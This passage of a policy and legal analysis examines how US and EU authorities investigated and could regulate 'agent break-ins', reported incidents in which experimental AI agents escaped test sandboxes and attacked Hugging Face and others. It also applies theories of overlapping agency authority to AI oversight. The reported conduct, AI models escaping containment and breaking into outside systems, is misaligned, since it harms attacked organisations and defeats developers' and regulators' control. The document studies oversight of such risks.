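Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted the users who saw misleading statements, the total would be much larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, which could cost far more.

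The nuisance claim is the more ambitious one. Nuisance law developed to deal with problems like blocked roads and polluted rivers, but in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) a California appeals court used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend the state's nuisance law to opioid marketing. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one private company does not interfere with a public right. Bonta answers that anyone with a connected computer is exposed to the next escape and should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves". If a judge accepts this, the remedy is unusually useful for safety because the court can order a company to remove a continuing danger, while damages would only pay for past harm. The judge would then have to decide what counts as a safe test.

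Florida has gone further than California. It is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers of the authorities involved. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

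The Commission first used these powers a few weeks after the break-ins, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

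Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could open in December or slip to January, and that officials also want to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

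The companies' best defence is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but an escape does not obviously count as such a test, because the developer meant to keep the model in a sandbox.

The Commission can respond that Article 55 of the same law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have very little effect. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on this argument, which is fairly strong if the company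 later sold a version of the model it was testing and weaker if the model was never released.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October, the same day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. American securities law requires a company going public to describe the main risks of investing in it, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic therefore warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, and that some bills in Congress could nationalise frontier systems or require their shutdown.

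These are striking statements for a company to make under threat of liability, and they may carry more weight than a blog post. But the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews such filings to check whether investors have the information they need, not whether the business is safe. A company that has adequately described a danger may go on creating it. Companies also have reason to list every conceivable risk, since a warning takes little effort to write and protects them from lawsuits. This makes it hard for readers to tell which risks executives actually expect.

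Securities law also measures harm by its effect on shareholders. A break-in that put a small hosting company out of business might not significantly affect Anthropic's finances, so Anthropic might not have to disclose it. A developer that stays private does not have to publish a prospectus.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Antitrust law could penalise the caution that other authorities want. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not make a similar commitment.

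Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini responded with a proposed class action. Lau and colleagues report that the suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The theory has some basis. If four carmakers agreed to stop improving their engines, their customers would have a good claim, and the Sherman Act of 1890 has no exception for AI.

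The subscribers must first prove an agreement, because companies may lawfully make the same decision separately. Altman's public reply gives them some evidence, but a promise to admit evaluators does not limit what OpenAI sells. Their case against Google and SpaceXAI looks weak, because an endorsement is not a commitment. They would also have to show that a slowdown left them with worse or more expensive products.

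Safety might be a poor defence if the companies were shown to have agreed to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. Informal approval from the White House would not help much either, since informal government approval did not protect the oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). The September accord is legally safer than a joint slowdown because it covers controls and audits and does not limit what the companies may build.

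The FTC and the Justice Department, which enforce federal antitrust law, said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That reasoning would probably protect a laboratory that warned its competitors about an escape. It does not extend to an agreement to train more slowly. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

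A law requiring every developer to slow down would remove most of the antitrust risk. So would a company's decision to pause on its own, as OpenAI did when it suspended training on its most capable models in late September. The risk is greatest for an agreement among competitors, which a company would want if it feared that pausing alone would only let the others catch up.

### What each authority could learn and stop

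| Authority | What it can obtain | First known formal step after OpenAI's announcement | Power over further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Documents and sworn testimony | Document demands after 12 weeks | Can ask a federal judge for an injunction |
| Super Intelligence Force | Whatever companies report | Reporting instruction after about 11 weeks | None evident |
| California attorney general | Subpoenaed records, then evidence in court | Subpoena after 10 weeks | Can ask a state judge to order changes |
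| European Commission | Information and access to models | Requests by mid-October, the first some weeks earlier | Can restrict models in Europe, but its power over testing is disputed |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | What a company must tell investors | Anthropic's public filing after 14 weeks | None |

Ten weeks is quick for a subpoena but very slow for AI testing, since the whole attack on Hugging Face took less than three days. None of these authorities appears to have stopped a test. OpenAI itself halted training, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Public pressure and the prospect of investigations may have influenced both decisions, but no official ordered either.

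Several investigators arguably found more than one would have. California learned of more than 80 incidents while the White House was relying on voluntary promises. The AI Office refused to rely only on the documents that the companies chose to provide. The FTC asked for marketing materials, which an engineer investigating the sandbox might never have thought to read. Having several investigators also protects against political interference, because a president can stop an investigation by the FTC but not one by California or the EU. Congress may join them from January, since Democrats won control of it in November and WilmerHale expects them to subpoena AI companies about how they test and monitor their models.

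There is still little evidence for this. A single regulator with a right to inspect laboratories might have had the full count in August without a subpoena. California's complaint also suggests that a company facing several lawsuits follows its lawyers' advice and gives each investigator as little as it can. The authorities may not be sharing what they have, because a document that OpenAI gives to the FTC does not automatically reach authorities in Brussels or Sacramento.

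A more basic objection is that none of these authorities was asking the right questions. After an escape, the urgent questions are whether the company can contain its next, more capable model, and whether it should run another test before showing that it can. The FTC has to ask about injured consumers, California about unfair practices and public rights, and the securities regulator about investors. A company could satisfy all of them by compensating its victims, correcting its advertising and warning its shareholders, and still run the next test in a sandbox that the model can escape.

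The objection is a little unfair to the Commission, because Virkkunen's officials did ask whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The American agencies that wrote the October practices had considered the same problem in much more detail, but they cannot compel anyone to follow their advice. The Commission's law may not apply to what happens inside a laboratory.

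## Theories of divided authority, tested on the cases

Political scientists and lawyers have argued for more than fifty years about whether government works better when several agencies share responsibility for a problem or when one agency has sole responsibility. Most of their examples concern weapons, forests or pollution, but the arguments apply to AI too. The six cases give some idea of which arguments are right.

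| Case | Route to authority | Tool | Binding force | Goal the statute sets | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office | Its duty to study copyright and advise Congress | Report | None | Authors' exclusive rights, limited by fair use | Judges, one case at a time, or Congress |
| FTC | A president's order, resting on the broad words of Section 5 | Proposed policy statement | None on companies | Protection from unfair and deceptive practices | A later majority of commissioners, whom the president can dismiss |
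| Standards bodies | Congress asked NIST for a framework; the EU's AI Act relies on private standards | Voluntary framework; harmonised standard | None directly, but other laws reward compliance | Better measurement (NIST); health, safety and rights (AI Act) | NIST's superiors; the European Commission and the EU's courts |
| FDA | A definition of "device" that covers software | Approval | Binds anyone selling a medical device | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Courts, Congress or, for low-risk products, a new commissioner |
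| Italy's Garante | The general terms of the GDPR | Emergency order and fine | Immediate | Protection of personal data | Italian courts |
| Agent break-ins | Consumer, nuisance and securities law, and the AI Act | Investigations, a lawsuit and a voluntary accord | Companies must answer formal demands; the accord binds nobody | Mostly the protection of consumers, investors and public rights | Courts and, for federal agencies, the president |

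Most of these bodies are older than the technology, and the AI Act is the only statute in the table that legislators wrote for AI. They wrote the others for goals such as honest advertising or fair treatment of authors. Most of the bodies act on finished products or past conduct, and only the FDA routinely decides whether a product may go on sale.

The agencies differ most in what they know and what they can compel. The Garante halted ChatGPT with a single order, and the FDA can keep a device off the market, but neither has a mandate to judge whether a model can break into computers. NIST's testing centre has studied that question closely but cannot compel companies to do anything. The European Commission comes closest to having both the power and the duty, though lawyers dispute whether its power covers testing.

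### When a second agency helps

The best-known defence of overlapping agencies is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. He had been on a plane that made an emergency landing after its rudder malfunctioned. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are redundant.

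Reformers of government wanted an administration in which no two offices did the same work. Landau objected that this works only if every office is perfect. He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that engineers can build a dependable system out of undependable parts if they add enough spares. Landau argues, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), that each spare adds to the cost, but the chance of failure falls much faster than the cost rises. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985), which Farnam Street quotes, uses the example of a car's brakes. If each of two independent circuits fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

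Agencies are much less reliable than brakes. Suppose three agencies examine an AI product for the same hazard and each misses it 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about one time in 37.

The same arithmetic makes harmless products more likely to be blocked. If each of three agencies can block a product, and each independently blocks a harmless one 10 percent of the time, a harmless product gets past all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so at least one agency blocks it about 27 percent of the time.

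Whether adding agencies is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous product could do. If 20 of every 1,000 products are dangerous, moving from one agency to three would catch five or six more of them but wrongly block about 168 more harmless ones. Three agencies are then better than one only if missing a dangerous product is at least 31 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That ratio is plausible for a model that could shut down a hospital's computers but doubtful for a program that marks essays.

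Landau's argument also requires the agencies to look for the same thing, and in most of the cases they did not. The Copyright Office considers how a developer obtained its books, the Garante how it handles personal data and the FTC what it tells customers. If the hazard is that a model helps someone write malware, none of the three is looking for it, so the probability that all three miss it is 1. President Obama once joked that the Interior Department looks after salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department looks after them in salt water. Neither department backs up the other, and American authority over AI is mostly divided in the same way.

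The agent break-ins came closer to real redundancy, because the FTC, California and the European Commission were all asking what had gone wrong in the same companies' tests. They also illustrate Landau's other argument, that an organisation with no duplication cannot detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him on this and applies it to the Pentagon, which commits to a single design for a weapon and so has nothing to compare it with. The Pentagon paid an average of more than $400 million for a rocket launch, and learned that this was too much only when SpaceX built a rocket that could do it for under $100 million.

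Similarly, OpenAI's public count of 27 incidents looked complete until California's investigators obtained a figure of more than 80. The Justice Department and the Copyright Office also exposed weak points in each other's reasoning on fair use. Neither could overrule the other, and a judge benefits from reading both. This second benefit of overlap depends less on anyone's power to block a product, and the cases support it better than they do the multiplication.

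### A common superior

In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew through volcanic ash near Jakarta and all four of its engines stopped. The plane could have flown on fewer engines, but the ash affected all of them. Engineers call this a common cause failure. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states that a system cannot fail less often than the common cause occurs, however many spares it has.

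A president who can dismiss the head of every agency is a possible common cause of failure. Suppose he stops all three agencies from acting 20 percent of the time, because he favours the company or wants the industry to grow, and the hazard always gets through in those cases. In the other 80 percent the agencies work as before, so the total chance of missing the hazard is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 0.22, which is about eight times the earlier figure.

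| Number of agencies | All miss the hazard, if independent | All miss it, with a common superior | At least one wrongly blocks a harmless product, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.440 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.272 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.222 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.206 | 0.344 |

Adding a fourth federal agency barely reduces the chance that everyone misses the hazard, which can never fall below 0.2 with federal agencies alone. Adding California's attorney general, who does not answer to the president, would cut that chance from 0.22 to about 0.07 if the attorney general misses the hazard 30 percent of the time. If the president held his agencies back more than about 28 percent of the time, the three federal agencies would do worse than one independent agency working alone.

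The 20 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will, has probably raised the real figure, but by less than if it had started at zero. Even before the ruling, the president chose the commissioners and named the chair, and he could dismiss the heads of the FDA and NIST. The ruling mainly added the commissions to the agencies that already had a common superior.

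The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court left open whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers", the officials whom agency heads appoint. If he can, his control could also extend to the people who run individual reviews and investigations. Congress could respond by breaking up commissions and spreading their powers among other agencies, but the additional agencies would be no more independent.

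Central control has advantages. A president can stop two agencies from giving a company contradictory orders, and he can push a slow agency to act. Central control also reduces wrongful blocks. If the president keeps all three agencies from blocking anything a fifth of the time, the chance that they block a harmless product falls from 0.27 to 0.22. Voters also know whom to hold responsible.

In *Designing Agencies* (2011), the law professor Jacob Gersen questions part of this defence, arguing that centralisation and coordination are different things. A president can coordinate agencies well only with accurate information, and most of it comes from the agencies. Officials who want a particular decision have a reason to slant their reports. If the president relies on slanted reports, the coordinated policy could turn out worse than separate decisions by agencies that had no reason to slant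 anything.

Gersen also describes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson's argument that voters may prefer an agency that is always slightly out of step with them to one that swings between extremes from one president to the next. The FTC made such a swing when it set aside its Rytr order after only a year. A new majority might well have done the same under the old rules, so *Slaughter* is little to blame, but it removes one of the things that slowed such reversals.

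After *Slaughter*, the case for divided authority in the United States depends much more on the states, the courts and foreign regulators than on the number of federal agencies. The FTC's claim that federal law overrides some state AI laws therefore matters despite its thin legal reasoning, because if it succeeded, it would remove the checks that are hardest for a president to disable.

The industry reasonably objects that fifty states make for many regulators who could hold up a product. If ten states could each block a product nationwide, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a harmless one, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one did. This objection applies less to investigations and disclosure rules than to powers of approval, because a company can answer ten subpoenas and keep selling.

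### Effort and credit

Officials, unlike airplane engines, might work less hard when they have a backup, so Landau's successors had to consider how officials act when they know that others share their task. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built a mathematical model in which a superior, such as Congress, decides how many agencies to give a task to. Each agency then chooses its policy or how hard to work.

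In Ting's model, extra agencies help the superior when their goals differ from the superior's. They help less if even one agency largely shares the superior's goals. That agency would have done the work well alone, but it can now leave the effort to the others, and the group may then achieve less than that agency would have alone. Ting also finds that a superior who can take a task away from an agency may not need a second agency, because the threat of losing the task is enough.

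Three independent agencies would each have to become much less careful before they together missed more hazards than one agency. In the example above, a single agency misses 30 percent of hazards. Three independent agencies do equally well if each misses 67 percent, since 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.3. If the three share a common superior, a much smaller decline in care would make them worse than one.

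The European response to ChatGPT partly fits Ting's account. Other authorities opened inquiries after the Garante acted, but none blocked the service, and none has published a final decision on the launch period. They may have been relying on Italy to do the work, but they may equally have thought the Italian order too harsh or preferred to wait for their joint task force.

Ting's theory fits the break-ins badly, because the problem he describes is worst where agencies produce a single result together and nobody can tell who contributed what. California, the FTC and the European Commission all pressed for evidence at the same time, but California went to court while the others were still investigating. An attorney general who sues OpenAI gets credit for his own suit, whatever the FTC does.

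William Buzbee, in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), considered problems that many regulators could address but none has been told to. Herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each keeps the profit from his own animals while all share the damage. In Buzbee's reversal of this example, a regulator who takes on an unassigned problem bears all the staff time, lawsuits and political trouble but gets only part of the credit, so regulators leave it alone. One of his examples was urban sprawl, which crosses town, county and state lines and doesn't match the boundaries of any one jurisdiction.

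His theory fits the years before the summer of 2026 quite well. Any of several authorities could have asked how AI companies isolated their tests, and none is known to have demanded an answer. The response to the 2020 order on agencies' powers over AI also fits, since researchers found plans from only five of 41 agencies. But ignorance would explain both facts too, because an agency with no machine-learning staff may not realise there is anything to ask. Once the break-ins were in the news, the incentives changed, because agencies could now gain attention by investigating and be blamed for staying silent. This pattern is discouraging for prevention, because early attention matters most for hazards that would do great harm the first time.

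### Overlap, underlap and old statutes

Gersen separates two choices that legislators make when they give out power: whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover all of a problem or only part of it. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies have power over the same matter, and he uses the term "underlap" for cases where neither does.

Federal authority over chatbots that discuss mental health has both overlaps and gaps. The FTC and the FDA could each act against a company whose chatbot poses as a licensed therapist, but a general-purpose assistant that gives the same advice needs no approval from either.

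Gersen points out that doubt about whether two agencies both have power is closely related to doubt about whether either does. He adds that Congress might leave such doubt on purpose, so that agencies compete to develop expertise and claim jurisdiction. That works only if agencies want more jurisdiction, and often they don't. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and lost in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The FDA denied for years that it could regulate tobacco before it tried to.

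Agencies have also been reluctant to claim authority over AI. The Department of Energy answered "None" when the White House asked about its powers, and the FDA opened its 2025 meeting on mental health by excluding general-purpose chatbots. *Loper Bright* has probably made agencies more reluctant, because they now risk a public defeat if they claim too much authority and are seldom taken to court for claiming too little.

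Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, are more hopeful about agencies that stretch their powers. They note that a divided Congress rarely updates its laws, so agencies must either adapt old statutes or leave new problems alone. A Jotwell review of their article opens with the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which banned dumping refuse in navigable waters so that ships could pass. Officials used it for that purpose for more than sixty years, then turned it against factories as concern about pollution grew. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that spilled aviation fuel counted as refuse. Congress passed a proper water pollution law in 1972.

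Freeman and Spence studied how the EPA applied the Clean Air Act to climate change and how the federal energy regulator adapted its powers to modern electricity markets. They thought agencies generally did this carefully because presidents, Congress and judges were watching. Much of what the agencies have done on AI fits that description. The Copyright Office analysed each fair use factor at length and asked for no new powers, and the FDA has kept close to its statute. In the Workado case, the FTC barely had to stretch an old rule to cover a false claim about accuracy.

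On state AI laws, however, the commissioners found a power to displace state law in a statute that does not mention such a power, and they did so at the request of the president, who can dismiss them. Freeman and Spence expected political supervision to make agencies cautious, but here it made one bolder. The courts have also become stricter with agencies since 2014. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA's use of the Clean Air Act to move power generation away from coal.

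The 1899 Act is a fairly encouraging precedent because officials made do with a poor statute until Congress passed a better one. But they could at least use that statute against the pollution itself. The old statutes that agencies apply to AI often let them address only something related to the hazard, such as what a company said about it.

### Goals that are hard to measure

Even an agency with the right powers may neglect part of its job. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies predictably do badly at goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with goals that are easier to measure. His main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife. Timber output is easy to measure, and critics have long accused the service of putting it first.

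Biber also uses the FDA as an example, because Congress told it to make sure that drugs are safe and effective and also to decide on them promptly. The same tension exists for AI devices. Companies and Congress can easily see how many devices the FDA has cleared and how long it took, while a tumour that a cleared program missed may never appear in any record. Devices with no reported clinical validation are recalled at a higher rate, as Biber would expect, though this does not prove that the FDA was hurrying.

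NIST's testing centre may run into the same difficulty. The commerce secretary told it to test models for dangerous abilities and also to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Those tasks would conflict if a test made a leading American model look dangerous. The secretary could see much more easily whether the centre had helped the companies than whether it had tested thoroughly.

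Biber's theory explains less about the Copyright Office, because Congress never made AI safety even a secondary goal of the office. The office can therefore ignore AI safety and still do its job.

Biber considers several remedies. Congress can take the decision back, though it has little time. It can split an agency so that each part has one goal, but this is difficult when the goals concern the same resource, such as a forest. It can order an agency to find better ways to measure what it neglects, but staff who joined to do something else may resist. It can also bring in a second agency that prioritizes the neglected goal.

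Biber calls the second agency a lobbyist if it can only comment. If it has the power to say no, as the Fish and Wildlife Service does, it acts as a regulator of the first agency. Other federal agencies must consult the Service to make sure their projects will not drive an endangered species to extinction, and private groups can sue them if they don't. This is more effective than commenting, but the lawsuits make it much more expensive.

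None of the American bodies in the six cases has a comparable power to promote AI safety. NIST's centre could act as a lobbyist, for instance by telling the FDA how a model behaves under attack, but the FDA could ignore it. The Copyright Office was in a similarly weak position when the Justice Department told a court to give its views no deference.

### Ways of coordinating

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) avoid the word "redundancy" because it suggests that agencies are doing the same job twice. More often, they say, each agency is responsible for part of a larger problem. They expect mergers of agencies to disappoint, since legislators will always have reasons to divide power, and they recommend better coordination instead. Most of their main coordination tools have some counterpart in the AI cases.

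| Tool | How it works | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One agency seeks another's views, which it may be free to ignore, obliged to answer or unable to act against | The Copyright Office's traditional role in the government's fair use briefs |
| Agreement | Agencies set out in writing who will do what and what they will share | None known among the main investigators of the break-ins |
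| Joint policymaking | Agencies write a rule or guidance together | The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Presidential management | The White House directs agencies through councils, task forces and reviews | The Super Intelligence Force |

Of all the cases, the October practices best support coordination. NIST knew about measurement and testing, and the other two knew about attacks on networks, so together they probably wrote more useful advice than any of them would have alone. The FTC could have used similar help. Its commissioners published a statement about accuracy without settling how to measure it, while NIST's scientists have spent years on how to measure whether a system works.

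Such help would also matter in court. Freeman and Rossi expect judges to respect a coordinated decision if working together improved the analysis, but not merely because several agencies agree. They wrote when *Chevron* was still law, but their point fits even better with *Skidmore*, which courts still apply.

Their article has aged less well on presidential management. They thought presidential leadership would be crucial and that existing political and legal checks could handle any overreach. One of those checks was commissioners' protection from dismissal. The Super Intelligence Force brings the FTC's chairman into a White House project on AI while his agency is investigating AI companies. It may help officials share what they know, but it also makes it easier for one person to order all of them not to act.

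The European data protection authorities face less of this danger when they coordinate. They agreed through their common board on the questions to ask about a model's training data, but each authority still decides its own cases. They share information and methods but have no common superior. This makes enforcement inconsistent, since a company may get a warning in Dublin for something that would bring a fine in Rome.

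### Recent writing on AI

Scholars who apply these ideas to AI disagree about the main problem. In *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) say it is the limits that statutes place on each agency's authority. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, may have power over AI in telecommunications but not in medicine or finance, and some uses of AI may fall under no agency's authority. They still prefer existing agencies to a single AI regulator, which they think would have serious drawbacks and had no prospect of being created soon. They think agencies that share information can oversee AI more completely than any one of them could alone.

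They also argue that agencies can act on widespread or future risks, while a private plaintiff must show a concrete injury before suing. This is true of investigations, since the FTC did not need an injured customer to demand documents from OpenAI. It is less true of unfairness cases, which the FTC can win only by proving actual or likely substantial injury.

Sharma and Rozenshtein count uniform standards among the advantages of federal agencies, because companies would not face a different rule in every state. They also warn that a change of administration can reverse an agency's approach to AI. Since *Slaughter*, it has become harder to have uniform standards without a greater risk of such reversals. If one federal standard replaces the states' rules, a single election can change it nationwide.

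Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) that the main difficulty is the technology. A general-purpose model can do so many things that no detailed rule will suit them all, and performance standards and after-the-fact lawsuits are also hard to apply. They would have regulators require companies to manage their own risks actively, which they stress takes vigilant agencies with money and very good staff. On this view, the number of agencies matters less than whether any of them can tell a serious safety plan from one written for show. The break-ins support that point, because the companies already had procedures for isolating their tests, and outsiders learned how poorly these worked only after agents had escaped.

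In Europe the argument is about which authority should take a case when several could. Gersen criticised American judges for presuming that Congress gives only one agency the power to interpret a statute, because this deprives Congress of the benefits of competition between agencies. *Loper Bright* has made that dispute less important in the United States, where judges now interpret statutes themselves. But the Court of Rome adopted a similar presumption when it ruled that the Garante had lost jurisdiction over its OpenAI case to the Irish authority. The European rule was meant to prevent 27 authorities from pursuing the same company, but Christakis and Monga fear that it may leave no authority able to pursue OpenAI over ChatGPT's first months.

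## Which AI safety risks existing agencies can act on

Agencies can back each other up only if each has some power over the risk in question. The three powers that matter most before a product does any harm are making a company hand over information, requiring tests before a release, and stopping the release. The table shows whether any US federal agency has these powers over each of six risks, and under which statute. It leaves out state laws and the EU's AI Act.

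| Risk | Compel information | Require tests before release | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a model | Partly: FTC Act, for consumer protection; Defense Production Act, if the president invokes it | No | Doubtful: Export Control Reform Act, on national security grounds |
| Help with cyberattacks | Partly: the same two statutes | No: the 2026 federal review is voluntary | Doubtful: Commerce did it in June 2026 under the Export Control Reform Act |
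| Help with biological weapons | Partly: the same two statutes | No | Doubtful: Export Control Reform Act |
| Discrimination | Yes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (jobs), Fair Housing Act, Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Only afterwards, through a court order or settlement |
| Deception of users | Yes: FTC Act | No, unless an order against that company requires them | Only afterwards, under the FTC Act |
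| Failure of a physical product | Yes: Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act; Motor Vehicle Safety Act; Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes for many medical devices and for aircraft; no for cars | Yes for the same devices and aircraft; recalls for most other products |

The first three risks are coverage gaps because no agency has both the power and the duty to deal with them before a release. Agencies also lack the power to act in advance against discrimination and deception, but that matters less because those harms, unlike an epidemic, can be corrected afterward. For example, an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, and a company can refund a misled customer.

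### Products, discrimination and deception

Federal power is strongest over physical products, but it varies widely by product. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft's design before an airline can fly it, and the FDA reviews many medical devices before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no such power over cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a defect. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires outside laboratories to test children's products for hazards such as lead and small parts, but a talking toy could pass those tests and still give a child dangerous advice.

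Three agencies cover most AI discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can demand an employer's records, the housing department can investigate landlords, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can investigate lenders. Bank regulators can go further, because the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine firms that do work for banks without waiting for a complaint. But civil rights statutes mostly apply to whoever makes the decision, and there may be several contractors between that party and the company that built the model. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge let a job applicant sue a software vendor as the employers' agent, which makes it somewhat easier to apply these statutes to vendors.

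The FTC, which polices deception, can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power, in Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to ask seven companies how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. But it must build a case before it can stop a product. Rite Aid, for example, had used facial recognition for years before it accepted a five-year ban on using it.

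### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The Justice Department can prosecute a person who uses an AI model to break into a computer, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directed it to prioritize such cases. The order created only a voluntary review of the models themselves. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models it covers, and the government asks developers for access to a new model 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. The Congressional Research Service notes that a dangerous model could escape review if its developer declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly,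 or if 30 days proved too short.

Federal law on biological weapons strictly regulates pathogens but barely covers AI models. Under a 2002 bioterrorism statute, laboratories must register with the government before they handle listed germs and toxins, and officials can inspect them. AI companies do not handle these materials, so they do not have to register. It is also a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help an organisation do so, but a developer whose model helps a stranger build one does not know that it is helping.

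Export law might cover some of what a model tells people. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item, such as certain pathogens. But export rules apply mainly to foreigners, so an American terrorist could lawfully receive the same answer. The rules also exempt much published information.

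Loss of control has the weakest coverage. The FTC can ask about it, as it did in its document demands after the agent break-ins, but to bring a case it must connect the answers to consumers. A president could also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to keep industry ready for war. In January 2024 the Biden administration began using it to make developers of the most powerful systems report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement applied only to tests that companies chose to run. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. A later president could try the same thing without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, most of which would otherwise expire.

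Members of both parties have recognised this gap. After the attack on Hugging Face, they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

### How Commerce stopped a release

A federal department has stopped a frontier model once, using export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. From then on the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, presumably because it could not check each user's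 nationality.

The department lifted its restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the rest on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

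The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but a chatbot user sees only the answers, not the weights or source code. In 2016 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

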